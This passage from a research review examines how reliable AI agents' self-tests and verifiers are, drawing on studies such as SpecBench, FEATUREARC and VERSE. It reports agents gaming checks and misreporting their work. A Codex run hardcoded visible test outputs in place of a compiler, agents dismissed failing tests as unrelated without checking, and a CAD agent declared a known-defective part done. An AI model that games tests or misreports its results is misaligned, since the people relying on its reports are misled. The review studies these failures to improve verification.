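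Narrow tests and general checks often occur together. Of the 249 wrong submissions in the finite element study, 220 (88%) had at least one of these weaknesses and 137 had both. The two weaknesses need different fixes. An agent that checks only symmetry would still miss the doubled stiffness, even if it tested more shapes. Comparing exact displacements would still miss the swapped matrix if the only shapes tested were cubes lined up with the axes.

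### A shared misunderstanding

In a task about metal that hardens as it stretches, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter. It used the same misreading to calculate the expected results for its tests. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the oracle's five checks.

The term "hardening modulus" is easy to misread because it can mean the rise in stress per unit of permanent strain or per unit of total strain. Suppose a metal has a stiffness of 200 GPa and a hardening modulus of 50 GPa, starts to deform permanently at a stress of 200 MPa, and is stretched by 0.2%. The final stress is 240 MPa under the first meaning and 250 MPa under the second. If the first is intended but an agent assumes the second, it will write a program that returns 250 MPa and a test that expects 250 MPa, so the test will not catch the error.

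More test cases and tighter tolerances don't help when the test's errors are correlated with the program's. The agent needs an expected value from another source, such as a published solution, a measurement or a test author who has read the specification independently.

### How far the percentages can be trusted

These percentages describe only the wrong submissions, so they don't show what share of all runs had inadequate tests or how often a program with inadequate tests is wrong. Hamdi and colleagues didn't classify the tests behind the 677 correct submissions. If 73% of those had equally narrow tests, narrow testing would not distinguish wrong submissions from correct ones.

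Language models also assigned the labels. Three judges read each run, the reference program and the oracle's results. They chose identical sets of labels for 104 submissions, and a fourth model chose the labels for the other 145. Every category's final share is higher than the first three judges' average. The share for errors common to the tests and the code rose from 23.4% to 28.5%.

The judges knew which oracle inputs had exposed each program's errors, so missing tests were easier to see in hindsight. The researchers read more than 20 runs themselves to define the categories, but they don't report checking the final labels against human ones. The examples are good evidence that each weakness occurs, but the exact share of each is less certain.

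### A separate tester

Hamdi and colleagues also tried dividing the work between two agents, an approach they describe as exploratory. One agent, the coder, writes the program. The other, the tester, reads the same task description, writes tests and runs them on the compiled program without seeing its source code. The tester sends the coder comments and the names of failed tests, and keeps its tests for the next version. Only the tester can approve the submission.

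The researchers measured reliability as the chance that three attempts at a task would all be correct, estimated from five attempts at each task. A task with three correct attempts out of five scores 10%, because only one of the ten possible groups of three contains no failure. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the average was 88.8%. Claude Opus 5 working alone scored 77.1% in SimpleAgent and 78.8% in OpenHands.

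This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a separate tester, because the models are different. Neither model worked alone as an agent in the study, but in single replies GPT-6 Astra scored 68.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 79.4%. With the roles reversed, the pair scored 84.7%, but that improvement is small in raw counts. Fable was right in 75 of 85 attempts with a tester and 74 in single replies. GPT-6 Astra gained more, from 70 to 79, though being able to run code may explain part of that.

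The two arrangements produced 170 submissions. The testers approved all of them, but 16 were wrong. Fifteen of the 16 came from two tasks in which the coder had to write the shape functions for one type of triangular element. When a version of the plate task supplied those functions, both pairs were right every time.

As testers, Fable and Astra approved eight wrong versions of the triangular shape functions in ten attempts. In a separate exercise, the researchers asked each model to write tests that accept the reference program and reject faulty versions the researchers had prepared. Both models scored 100% on the same functions, so the prepared faults were evidently easier to catch than the coders' actual mistakes.

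A tester can still find errors that the coder's own checks miss. In one run, Fable wrote a program for a rubber-like material and reproduced a known solution for uniform stretching to within about 10⁻¹¹. Astra tried other loads and meshes and found two faults. It found one by moving the whole boundary the same distance. The interior node should have moved by that distance too, but it didn't. This test is also a general consistency check, and it worked because Astra applied it to a mesh where the fault had an effect.

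### What a passing self-test is worth

The finite element study starts from wrong submissions, so it can't show how many wrong programs the agents caught and repaired before submitting. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this for ten agents on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. LLM judges identified the point in each run when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then repeated the agent's actions up to that point in a fresh environment and graded the result with the official tests.

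The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of runs. On average, their checks exposed an error in 61.4% of the wrong solutions and reported none in 90.3% of the correct ones. That makes α just under 0.39 and φ about 0.10. A reported error was therefore usually real (92.7%), but only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were correct.

The second figure is low partly because most first solutions were wrong. These averages imply that about 31% were correct before any check, so a pass raised the chance of being correct from roughly 31% to 52%. When their checks exposed a real error, the agents ended with a correct solution only 49.4% of the time. Checking and repair still helped overall, since the success rate rose by 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one.

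Luo and colleagues also trained smaller models to do this better. A small model wrote a solution, and a stronger model took over to check and repair it. The small model then learned from the stronger model's part of the successful runs. Three models trained this way solved 10 to 17 percentage points more tasks than before, and 4 to 9 points more than models trained on complete runs by the stronger model. This training probably worked better because it included examples of finding and repairing the kinds of mistakes the small models make themselves. Their first solutions also improved, so better checking accounts for only part of the gain.

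Self-tests were much less informative in *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which an agent builds a software feature in stages, each extending the code it wrote before. Hidden tests grade every stage, but the agent never sees the results and the system never restores an earlier version. Ten agents worked on 73 features with 263 stages.

The agent's last self-test passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that the last self-test passed in about 77% of the correct stages and 70% of the wrong ones. Used as a verifier, the self-test would have a false-accept rate α of 0.70 and a false-reject rate φ of 0.23, so 1 − α − φ is about 0.07. This value is zero for a verifier whose verdicts don't depend on the work, and about 0.52 for the terminal agents.

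Part of the difference comes from timing. Luo and colleagues count the errors that checks expose in the first complete solution, while Wang and colleagues look at the last test before the agent stops. By then the agent has had a chance to repair whatever its tests found, so the remaining errors are mostly ones its tests can't detect. A test suite can therefore be useful during the work but give little evidence about the remaining errors once every test passes.

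The previous stage's result predicted whether the next stage would pass much better than the agent's self-test did. After a stage that passed the hidden tests, 70.2% of the next stages passed the tests for their new behaviour, compared with 71.3% of those that also had a passing self-test. After a failed stage, these figures were 22.6% and 24.5%. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

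Agents also explained away failed tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent claimed that the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. It had confirmed this by running the test on the earlier code in only 23 of those stages. The claim may sometimes have been right, since 45.2% of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests.

Hidden tests can be unfair if they require something the task never mentioned. To check this, Wang and colleagues examined stages that started from correct code, where the agent's tests covered every stated requirement and passed, but the code failed the hidden tests. One researcher studied a random 60 of the 239 such stages. The specifications stated the failed expectation outright in 34 of them and implied it in 12. In the other 14, it followed from the existing code. The agents had the information they needed, but had written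 tests for the right requirement with the wrong expected result, or had overlooked a case.

These labels also came from LLM judges, but Wang and colleagues validated them. One researcher labelled 180 stages without seeing the judges' answers and agreed with the judges on 89% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the label.

### Measuring before claiming success

A harness can require evidence before it accepts an agent's claim that the work is finished. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested this rule on computer-aided design. Agents wrote code that builds mechanical parts, such as brackets and flanges, from written descriptions. The oracle measured the finished shape directly and compared it with the required dimensions, hole positions and volume. Four language models each attempted 13 tasks three times, for a total of 156 attempts in each arrangement.

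The researchers counted "silent failures", in which the agent produces a valid solid and claims to be done but gets at least one requirement wrong. When the models wrote the code in a single reply, they claimed success 153 times, and 22 of those claims were silent failures. The models' average stated confidence was 97%. In the other setup, the harness ran the code and returned the part's measurements, without the target values or a verdict. It accepted a claim only after the agent had seen the measurements of its final version. Silent failures fell to five, and the share of claims that were correct rose from 64% to 96%.

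That comparison combines the effects of the measurements, the chance to revise, and the rule about claims. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore ran another 156 attempts with the same measurements but an older rule, which let an agent change the code and claim success before seeing the new code measured. Fourteen of these attempts failed silently, compared with five under the strict rule. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.056), and one of the four models did slightly worse under the strict rule. The effect on claims was clearer, with 68% correct under the older rule and 96% under the strict one. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because two models ran under the older rule three months later than under the strict one.

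The strict rule addresses the weakness seen in SimpleAgent's untested final edits, but it can't make an agent act on what it sees. One agent built a bushing, a hollow cylindrical sleeve, with a hole that measured 15 mm deep instead of the required 30 mm. The agent noted that the hole was half the required length but still reported that it was done, with 60% confidence.

The oracle also missed some defects. The original version accepted a plate whose holes stopped after 5 mm, although the plate was 8 mm thick and the holes should have gone right through. During the study, the researchers added checks on depth, position and other properties, then regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass. The original checks had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that collection. The counts of 22 and five come from the repaired oracle.

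One of the researchers, a mechanical engineer who had written neither the tasks nor the oracle, graded 81 of the parts without seeing the oracle's verdicts. The engineer's grades differed from the oracle's on 14 parts, and ten of those differences concerned one L-shaped bracket. The description gave a base of 60 × 40 mm and a wall 8 mm thick. The bracket is 40 mm deep if the wall stands on the base, as the oracle required, and 48 mm deep if the wall stands beside it, as the engineer read the description.

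Measurements can't show which interpretation of an ambiguous description is right. An agent that intends to make a 48 mm bracket will measure 48 mm and correctly conclude that it has built what it intended. Three of the five silent failures under the strict rule were L-shaped brackets. Without that task, the strict rule still cut silent failures from 16 to two in 144 attempts, so its benefit doesn't depend on the ambiguous description.

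### Supplying ready-made checks

If agents write weak tests, somebody else could write better ones for them. Ning and colleagues tried this with faulty scientific programs from SciCode, a benchmark of research calculations. They gave two groups of agents the same program, language model and written list of checks, including the inputs and tolerances. One group also received working code that ran the checks, while the other had to write its own. A separate grader decided whether the whole program was correct.

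Across 15 tasks with two attempts each, the agents with only the written checks repaired 26 of 30 programs, and those with the ready-made checks repaired 29. The ready-made checks did better on three tasks, the written ones did better on one, and 11 tasks tied. A three-to-one split could easily be due to chance (p = 0.625). On task 37, where the written checks did better, the agents using them repaired the program in both attempts, while those with the ready-made checks succeeded in one. The groups also differed by only one attempt on two of the three tasks where the ready-made checks did better.

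Other sets of tasks gave mixed results:

| Tasks | Written checks only | With ready-made checks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 SciCode tasks | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| 12 other SciCode tasks | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| 5 SciCode tasks already used to develop the checks | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 12 tasks on solving physical equations | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

The largest difference comes from tasks the researchers used while developing the checks, so it may not carry over to new tasks. In two of the rows, the agents with written checks already succeeded so often that they had little room to improve.

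The checks also covered few of the real errors. All 15 starting programs in the main comparison were wrong, but the ready-made checks flagged only three, an α of 0.8. Ning and colleagues had tested the checks beforehand for seven of the tasks. The checks accepted every correct program they ran on and caught all seven planted faults, but they flagged only one of the seven faulty programs that agents had to repair. Each planted fault violated a rule that one of the checks tested, but most of the real mistakes did not.

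Even the gains didn't clearly come from the checks' results. In two of the three tasks where agents did better with the ready-made checks, the starting program already passed every check. One of these programs simulated moving molecules. The successful agents wrote their own Python code to find its errors, which were in the pressure and in the treatment of molecules that cross the edge of the simulated box.

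Both groups had the correct rules in writing, which could prevent some misunderstandings and warn agents against relying on general properties. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of not having to program a check, which is smaller than the benefit of having a trusted expected value at all. Agents with ready-made checks used 87% more processor time running code on the 15 tasks, but they produced 31% less text on the physical equations, which saves model costs. Ning and colleagues didn't record how long it took to write the checks, so the experiment doesn't show whether preparing them saved effort overall.

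## Visible scores against hidden tests as search continues

An agent that works against the same tests for a hundred steps has many chances to find a program that passes them without doing the whole task. To check for this, researchers let the agent run the visible tests without limit, also score its programs on hidden tests, and track both scores as the search continues.

The gap between visible and hidden scores is easy to misread, so the hidden score matters as much as the gap. Suppose a program passes 50% of the visible tests and 40% of the hidden ones after ten steps. If it passes 100% and 70% after a hundred steps, the gap has grown from 10 to 30 points, but the program is better. If it instead passes 100% and 20%, the gap is 80 points and the program is worse. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

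### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 tasks in which an agent writes a whole system. The researchers' reference programs range from about 1,500 lines, for a parser of a common data format, to about 110,000, for an operating system kernel. Each passes all the tests, so the tasks are possible.

The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and the visible tests, each of which covers one feature. The hidden tests combine features. The specification warns that people will use the system in this way, and the researchers say the hidden tests add no new requirements. They define

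gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

One task is to build a database that answers SQL queries. Separate visible tests check that it can join two tables, group rows, and filter the groups. A user might want all three at once, for example to list the departments with more than ten employees when the department names are in a second table. One agent wrote separate code for each feature, and its grouping code couldn't find columns that the join had brought in from the other table, so combined queries failed. The program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. This task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about 9 points.

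Zhao and colleagues tested three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, and ran OpenCode with several language models. Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, while hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points. Models that did worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had larger gaps, although their visible scores nearly matched those of stronger models.

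Larger tasks had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The fit has an R² of 0.21, so length explains about a fifth of the variation and poorly predicts the gap on any single task.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger systems have many more interactions between features. Ten features can form 45 pairs, while 40 can form 780. The short tasks average 53 visible tests and the long ones 54, although the long reference programs have about nine times as many lines. Most of the short tasks are also in Python, while the long ones are in C or Go. The trend could therefore reflect length, thinner testing or a harder programming language.

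### Search strategies and search length

The researchers also varied how the agent searches. AIDE builds a tree of versions and usually extends the one with the highest visible score. A linear search improves one version after another and returns the last. Autoresearch also works in a single chain, but it keeps the version with the best visible score so far.

No strategy was best for every agent. With Codex, AIDE gave the highest hidden score and Autoresearch gave the largest gap between visible and hidden scores. With OpenCode, AIDE gave the largest gap. Claude Code's gap was similar under all three strategies.

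More steps didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores. The average gap across the middle half of runs never reached zero. It rose late in the search under AIDE and the linear strategy, and stayed flatter under Autoresearch. The 90th percentile remained high and often increased. These results include the gap at each step but not the hidden score, so they don't show whether the programs were getting worse or their visible scores were rising faster than their hidden ones.

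In one run, Codex, searching with AIDE, was asked to write a compiler. It produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also produced a program that compiled nothing and instead stored the expected results of the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE, which compares only visible scores, selected the second program. The theory of imperfect checks predicts that search will select for verifier errors in this way.

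To narrow the gap, Zhao and colleagues made some of the combined tests visible and kept the hidden tests unchanged. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points for the SQL database, rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed for several other tasks. The extra tests helped when the agent could write the combined features but had no signal that they were failing. They didn't give it the ability to solve harder design problems.

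### Faster kernels and better algorithms

The same team had already studied longer searches in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper at ICLR 2026. Agents using three language models optimised code for 100 steps. For 43 tasks from KernelBench, the visible score was the speed of one GPU kernel on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training whole neural networks that used it. Ten more tasks came from ALE-Bench, where the goal is to find good approximate solutions to problems such as scheduling and packing. For these, the visible score used a limited set of test cases and the hidden score used the full set.

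In 73.8% of KernelBench cases and 46.8% of ALE-Bench cases, the visible score improved but the hidden score did not. The team counted all of these cases as reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without making the improvement it is meant to measure.

The KernelBench figure needs careful interpretation because the two scores measure different things. If an operation takes 2% of the training time, making it twice as fast speeds up training by only about 1%, and normal timing variation can hide that. The study also counted a case as reward hacking if the hidden evaluation failed. Some of the visible gains may have come from incorrect kernels, since KernelBench's tolerance lets many of them pass.

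The mismatch between visible and hidden gains on KernelBench grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The paper describes these figures both as the share of cases with only a visible gain and as the share with a visible gain minus the share with a hidden gain. Some growth is expected under either description, because a task can count only after the agent achieves a visible gain on it.

Suppose that after 10 steps, 40 of 100 tasks have a visible gain and 14 of those also have a hidden gain. After 100 steps, 95 have a visible gain and 37 of those also have a hidden gain. The gap between the two counts has grown from 26 to 58, yet hidden gains have more than doubled, and the share of visible gains that are matched by a hidden gain has risen slightly, from 35% to 39%. The published percentages are consistent with both this case and one in which the later steps achieve nothing useful.

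The experiments also tested self-critique. At certain points, the language model reviewed the history of the search and judged whether the agent was exploiting the visible score. If it found that the agent was, later prompts included a warning, but the tests didn't change. The table shows how often the agents improved their visible scores without improving on the hidden tests.

| When the model reviewed the search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
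|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After a gain in the best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped on KernelBench, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. The paper doesn't explain why self-critique would work only at that rate, so the improvement may not carry over to other runs. Reviewing each new best score had the best result on KernelBench and the worst on ALE-Bench. A lower percentage can mean that more visible gains are real or only that the agent makes fewer of them, and the study doesn't report which happened.

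### Noise and the choice of hidden data

A long search can also go wrong because the visible score is noisy. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that trains models for 30 Kaggle data science competitions. In one setup, the agent reported its own scores and chose its own validation data (the examples used to compare models). Its results on the hidden competition data peaked early and then declined, as in earlier studies.

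The researchers then split the data once for the whole search, hid the validation answers from the agent and scored every model in a separate environment. With this fixed evaluation, the decline disappeared, and the agent's average percentile rank on the competition leaderboards was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. Without it, the ranks were 56.8 and 56.3 after the same periods.

Choosing the final model with the validation data gave almost the same results as choosing it with data the search had never used. If the agent had been fitting its models to the validation data, the first method should have done worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation caused the earlier decline, because the search kept models that had been lucky in how the data were divided. But the fixed evaluation changed several things at once. The agent's own scoring code sometimes had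 bugs that gave perfect scores, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of those bugs from luck.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) also found little overfitting in ordinary use. Their agents developed models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. The hidden examples came from the same source as the visible ones. In one experiment, the agent learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. It did at least as well as agents that saw the full score.

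Such limited feedback also allows a mathematical guarantee. If the feedback can lead the agent to at most N different models, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the visible and true accuracies of all of them differ by no more than

√[ln(2N/δ) / (2n)]

where n is the number of validation examples. Suppose the agent submits up to 50 models and keeps the one that made the seventh improvement. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 submissions in about 14 million ways. That gives N = 14 million. With n = 5,000 and a total error probability of 5% shared equally among seven possible improvements, δ is about 0.007 and the limit is 4.7 percentage points.

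This guarantee covers only new examples from the same source. SpecBench's hidden tests differ from the visible ones by design, so an agent could follow the same feedback rule and still have a 65-point gap. The small gaps in Bertran and colleagues' study suggest that repeated use of the visible tests isn't enough to explain SpecBench's large gaps. The difference between single-feature and combined tests probably matters more.

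### When the agent controls or can query the verifier

Visible scores are even less informative when the agent writes the tests. In the Atari experiments by Guo and colleagues, agents edited both a game-playing program and its tests for ten rounds. Without an outside check, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests in all 35 combinations of model and game. In 15 of them, its score in hidden games was below the benchmark for random play.

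In one run of the game Breakout, the hidden score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the pass rate on the agent's own tests stayed near 1. Guo and colleagues argue that such a mismatch can arise without cheating, since narrow tests and shared misunderstandings, like those in the finite element study, have the same effect. The hidden games also behaved differently from the ones the agent could see, for example by sometimes repeating an earlier action, so some programs may have failed because conditions changed.

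In a comparison on Breakout, four models were given the same number of proposals under each rule. The average final hidden score was 7.7 without a gate, 13.9 with a gate based on the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with a hidden audit. The agent's own tests were therefore enough to get most of the gain seen with the hidden audit, although four models on one game are too few to establish how much the audit adds.

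Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, tested whether an agent would exploit a verifier that checks its explanations. The agent chose the data features, model type and settings for a prediction task, and gave reasons for its choices. The verifier reversed each choice the agent had defended. If the agent claimed that a feature was important, for example, the verifier removed the feature, retrained the model and measured the fall in accuracy. In its basic form, the score is

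score = sum of the falls in accuracy / number of claims

An agent can raise this average by making fewer claims. Suppose it makes eight claims, and reversing four of them lowers accuracy by 2 points each, while reversing the other four has no effect. The score is then 1 point. If the agent leaves out the four claims that have no effect, the score doubles to 2 points, although the model is the same.

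Lee and colleagues first checked whether the verifier had enough influence to be worth exploiting. They divided its average contribution to the search score by the standard deviation of the models' accuracy. In the normal configuration, this ratio was below 0.1 on all six datasets. They then raised the verifier's weight until the ratio reached 63.7 on one dataset. Even so, the number of claims did not fall significantly on any dataset. When they explained the scoring rule to the agent and told it to make fewer claims, it made 18% to 35% fewer on four of the six datasets.

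This seems to conflict with the widening gaps in the coding studies, but Lee and colleagues call their result largely structural. The agent saw its score but not the number of claims, and no search ran longer than 38 steps. The verifier they actually used also tested several feature claims together, so leaving out a claim didn't always raise the score.

When the agent could test features before submitting its claims, on four datasets it made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed. On Credit-G, a set of loan applications, the share that passed rose from 40% to 50%, but the verifier's score on hidden data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. This resembles the pattern in SpecBench, where the visible measure improves and the hidden one does not.

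The evidence is thin, because each arrangement had only three runs per dataset and most of the changes were no larger than the differences between repeated runs with identical settings. The verifier also scored models with ten or fewer features by a different rule. On Credit-G, that rule applied to every final model from agents that could test features and to none from agents that couldn't. The study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the coding results. It also measured explanations rather than working programs, and it hardly tested longer search.

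### Reward hacking or honest failure

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap in SpecBench as reward hacking, because a program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests. But a program can fail to meet the specification without exploiting the tests. Suppose each feature works in 90% of the situations that hidden tests create, and the failures are independent. Hidden tests that each combine four features would then pass about 66% of the time. An agent that tried to build every feature properly could pass all the simple visible tests and still have a gap of 34 points.

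Much of SpecBench's evidence points to such failures. Zhao and colleagues examined the programs and found that features that didn't work together and unhandled edge cases were much more common than deliberate exploits, which were rare. They say the agent in the SQL example wasn't deliberately reward hacking. The larger gaps of weaker models also fit this explanation, since those models would have more trouble designing a system whose parts work together.

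Another example is Claude's C Compiler, which a language model wrote under continuous human supervision. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. Nobody had optimised the compiler against SpecBench, so the 14.5-point gap can't come from exploiting SpecBench's visible tests. Its developers had used another test suite, which contains only valid programs, and the gap is better described as an omission in that suite than as reward hacking, the term Zhao and colleagues use.

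Other researchers don't treat the gap between visible and hidden test results as sufficient evidence of cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that ordinary coding errors can also make a program pass visible tests and fail hidden ones. Its monitor therefore also checks the code for values copied from the visible tests or fixed answers that would not work on other inputs.

*EvilGenie* (2025) compared hidden test results with labels that people had checked. Some honest attempts failed the hidden tests. In three cases, an agent used a shortcut that passed both the visible and hidden tests because the problem's test cases were poor. Using the gap between visible and hidden scores to detect reward hacking can therefore produce both false positives and false negatives.

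The search history of the compiler run shows that AIDE chose a version that stored the expected answers over one with a much higher hidden score. The stored answers and the drop in hidden score clearly indicate reward hacking. In the SQL case, the code contained real but incomplete features. When the researchers added combined tests to that task, the gap between visible and hidden scores nearly closed, which suggests that missing information caused much of it.

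Bertran and colleagues developed a test for exploitation of validation data that doesn't require reading the code. They gave some agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the visible score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the visible result was more than 10% better than the hidden one. They then gave a fresh agent the training data and a very short description of the method, but no validation data. If it couldn't reproduce the visible result, the gain probably depended on details of the validation data. The test flagged all the exploiting checkpoints and cleared 91% of the non-exploiting ones.

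The researchers had told these agents to exploit the data, so the test may work less well on subtler cases. It also detects only dependence on the particular visible tests. A fresh agent given a description of the faulty SQL design might well reproduce both its perfect visible score and its failures on combined queries. The test would then correctly find no such dependence, even though the database was unfit for use.

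Reward hacking could be defined broadly as any score that rises without a real improvement. The workshop study's label would then fit most of its cases, except those where timing noise masked a small gain on the hidden tests, but the definition would group together causes that need different remedies. A stored answer calls for a verifier that the agent can't exploit, while a faulty design may call for combined tests or a more capable model. SpecBench's gap and the workshop percentages measure how far visible success overstates hidden success, not how often agents exploit their tests.

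## Changing the check while an agent's harness evolves

Scoring one search on visible and hidden tests shows how far the two scores diverge, but not how the agent would have turned out under a different check. To learn that, researchers have to repeat the improvement process with the check changed. Wang and Qi did this by flipping verdicts, but only for a single choice among eight prompts. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran several versions of a longer process, each for six rounds.

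### Trial runs before an edit

The system uses two language models with fixed weights, an executor and an optimizer. The executor fixes software bugs from SWE-rebench, a collection of GitHub issues. The optimizer reads records of the executor's attempts at 110 training tasks and edits the executor's harness. In each round it writes up to three candidate harnesses. The system compares them on a few training tasks, keeps the best one and scores it on 50 validation tasks. The optimizer is told which validation tasks its edit fixed or broke, but never sees their content. After the last round, the system tests the harness with the best validation score on 108 new tasks.

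Wang and colleagues started from an existing optimizer, Meta-Harness, and varied whether it could do trial runs and whether it could edit itself. Trial runs let the optimizer run a draft harness on a training task and see whether the task's tests pass before it submits the draft; otherwise, it gets test results only after the round is over. Self-editing lets the optimizer change its own prompts, tools and notes as well as the executor's harness.

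| Optimizer | Selected round | Test accuracy, selected harness | Test accuracy, final harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial harness) | – | 33.95% | 33.95% |
| Standard Meta-Harness | 4 | 39.20% | 35.80% |
| Self-editing, no trial runs | 0 | 31.79% | 31.79% |
| Trial runs, no self-editing | 5 | 39.81% | 37.65% |
| Self-editing and trial runs | 6 | 41.05% | 41.05% |

Each percentage averages three tests of the same harness, but each optimizer had only one six-round run. Trial runs alone raised the standard optimizer's result by 0.6 percentage points, equivalent to less than one of the 108 tasks. Self-editing added another 1.2 points when the optimizer also had trial runs.

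In the run of self-editing without trial runs, no edited harness beat the initial one in validation, so the system selected the initial harness and tested it again. The 33.95% and 31.79% are therefore two measurements of the same harness. They differ by 2.2 points, more than the gap between the best and worst of the top three optimizers (41.05% and 39.20%). Repeated optimization runs can differ even more: with another pair of models, three runs of the standard optimizer ended at 29.0%, 30.3% and 32.4%. The comparison is therefore too noisy to rank the top three optimizers.

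Luck also affected the validation scores. The initial harness passed 20 of the 50 validation tasks in the run with self-editing alone, but only 17 in the run with both features. The optimizer in the self-editing run therefore had a higher score to beat, and the validation score in the other run rose only to 20. The gap between the runs is clearer on the new test tasks, where their final harnesses differ by about ten tasks out of 108.

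Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Terminal-Bench with other models and three rounds. The initial harness, the standard optimizer and self-editing alone all reached 37.1%, trial runs alone reached 39.0%, and self-editing combined with trial runs reached 39.3%. The order is similar to that in the first comparison, but the best and worst results differ by only two of the 89 tasks.

### What each optimizer learned

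The records of the two self-editing runs are more informative than the scores. Both optimizers began by reading the same 110 training tasks and found similar causes of failure, such as empty patches and repeated commands.

The optimizer without trial runs then submitted a large harness in eight files. One part was meant to rescue attempts that stopped early, but it returned output that the surrounding software rejected. This error appeared in 13 of 50 validation runs and 40 of the next 110 training runs. The optimizer found it only in the second round. In later rounds, the optimizer extended the rescue code and added a cache that answered repeated commands with outdated results. These edits broke three more validation tasks.

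Before the fourth round, this optimizer wrote its own checking tool, which loaded the harness code and fed it made-up model replies. This functional check could show that the code ran, but not whether the executor solved more tasks with it. In its notes from this period, the optimizer wrote that it should "stop paying for code layers". In the fifth round, it discarded its edits and returned to the initial harness plus one small editing tool. After the last round, it wrote that harnesses of different sizes scored differently "for reasons I cannot see".

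The optimizer that could do trial runs tested its first draft on a real task, and the new code ran without error. The submitted harness caused no errors in 50 validation runs. Later the optimizer built a tool that ran the old and new harnesses on the same training tasks. It also added a rule to its own prompt that any conclusion from reading a record is only a hypothesis until the executor has run.

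A few trials would probably have exposed the faulty rescue code. The plan allowed eight trials for each candidate. If the error appears in 26% to 36% of runs, eight independent trials have a 91% to 97% chance of producing it at least once.

The experiment compares getting some training-test results before submission with getting all of them afterwards. It doesn't compare a functional check with an oracle, because every optimizer eventually received results from the same training tests. The optimizers with trial runs could also use up to 24 extra executions per round, so they had more information and had it earlier.

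### Why reading the old records again has a limit

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for running drafts. Suppose a tool call failed either because its arguments were wrong or because it ran out of time, and each cause needs a different repair. Let λ be the probability that the arguments were wrong before anyone looks at the evidence. The optimizer has a log of the failure. The overlap between what the log would contain under the two causes is

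β₀ = sum over all possible logs e of √[P₁(e) × P₂(e)]

where P₁(e) and P₂(e) are the probabilities of log e under each cause. The overlap is 1 if the log is equally likely to read the same way under both causes, and 0 if it always reveals the cause. If every further check only re-analyses the log, the chance of choosing the wrong repair is at least

λ(1 − λ)β₀²

no matter how many checks the optimizer makes.

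For example, suppose the two causes are equally likely, and a message appears in the log after 80% of argument failures and 20% of timeouts. Then β₀ = √(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8, and the floor is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 16%. The optimizer does best by trusting the message, but it still chooses the wrong repair 20% of the time, and rereading the log can't lower that rate.

Suppose the optimizer corrects the arguments and runs the task. The trial passes 90% of the time if the arguments were the cause and 10% of the time if they weren't. If the optimizer trusts the trial when it disagrees with the log, its error rate falls to 10%, which is lower than it could achieve by reading the log alone.

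Each check has its own overlap, ρ, computed the same way from its possible results. After n checks, the lowest achievable error is at most ½β₀ρ₁ρ₂…ρₙ. A check whose result doesn't depend on the cause has ρ = 1 and leaves this limit unchanged. The tool with made-up replies could distinguish code that crashed from code that ran, but it gave the same result for a useful edit and a useless one.

The floor applies to the best possible decision from the evidence. A real optimizer may misread a log and correct the mistake by rereading it. New training results after each round also add evidence, with or without trial runs. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the optimizer without trial runs had to fail.

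Another experiment suggests how hard the diagnosis is in practice. Wang and colleagues inserted a single fault into successful runs and had a language model read the resulting failures. Across 1,354 failures, the model's first guess at the fault type was right 62.0% of the time, and it named the faulty step or one next to it 57.3% of the time. The floor comes only from ambiguous records, but the model could also have made these errors by reading the records poorly.

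### Results of the full system

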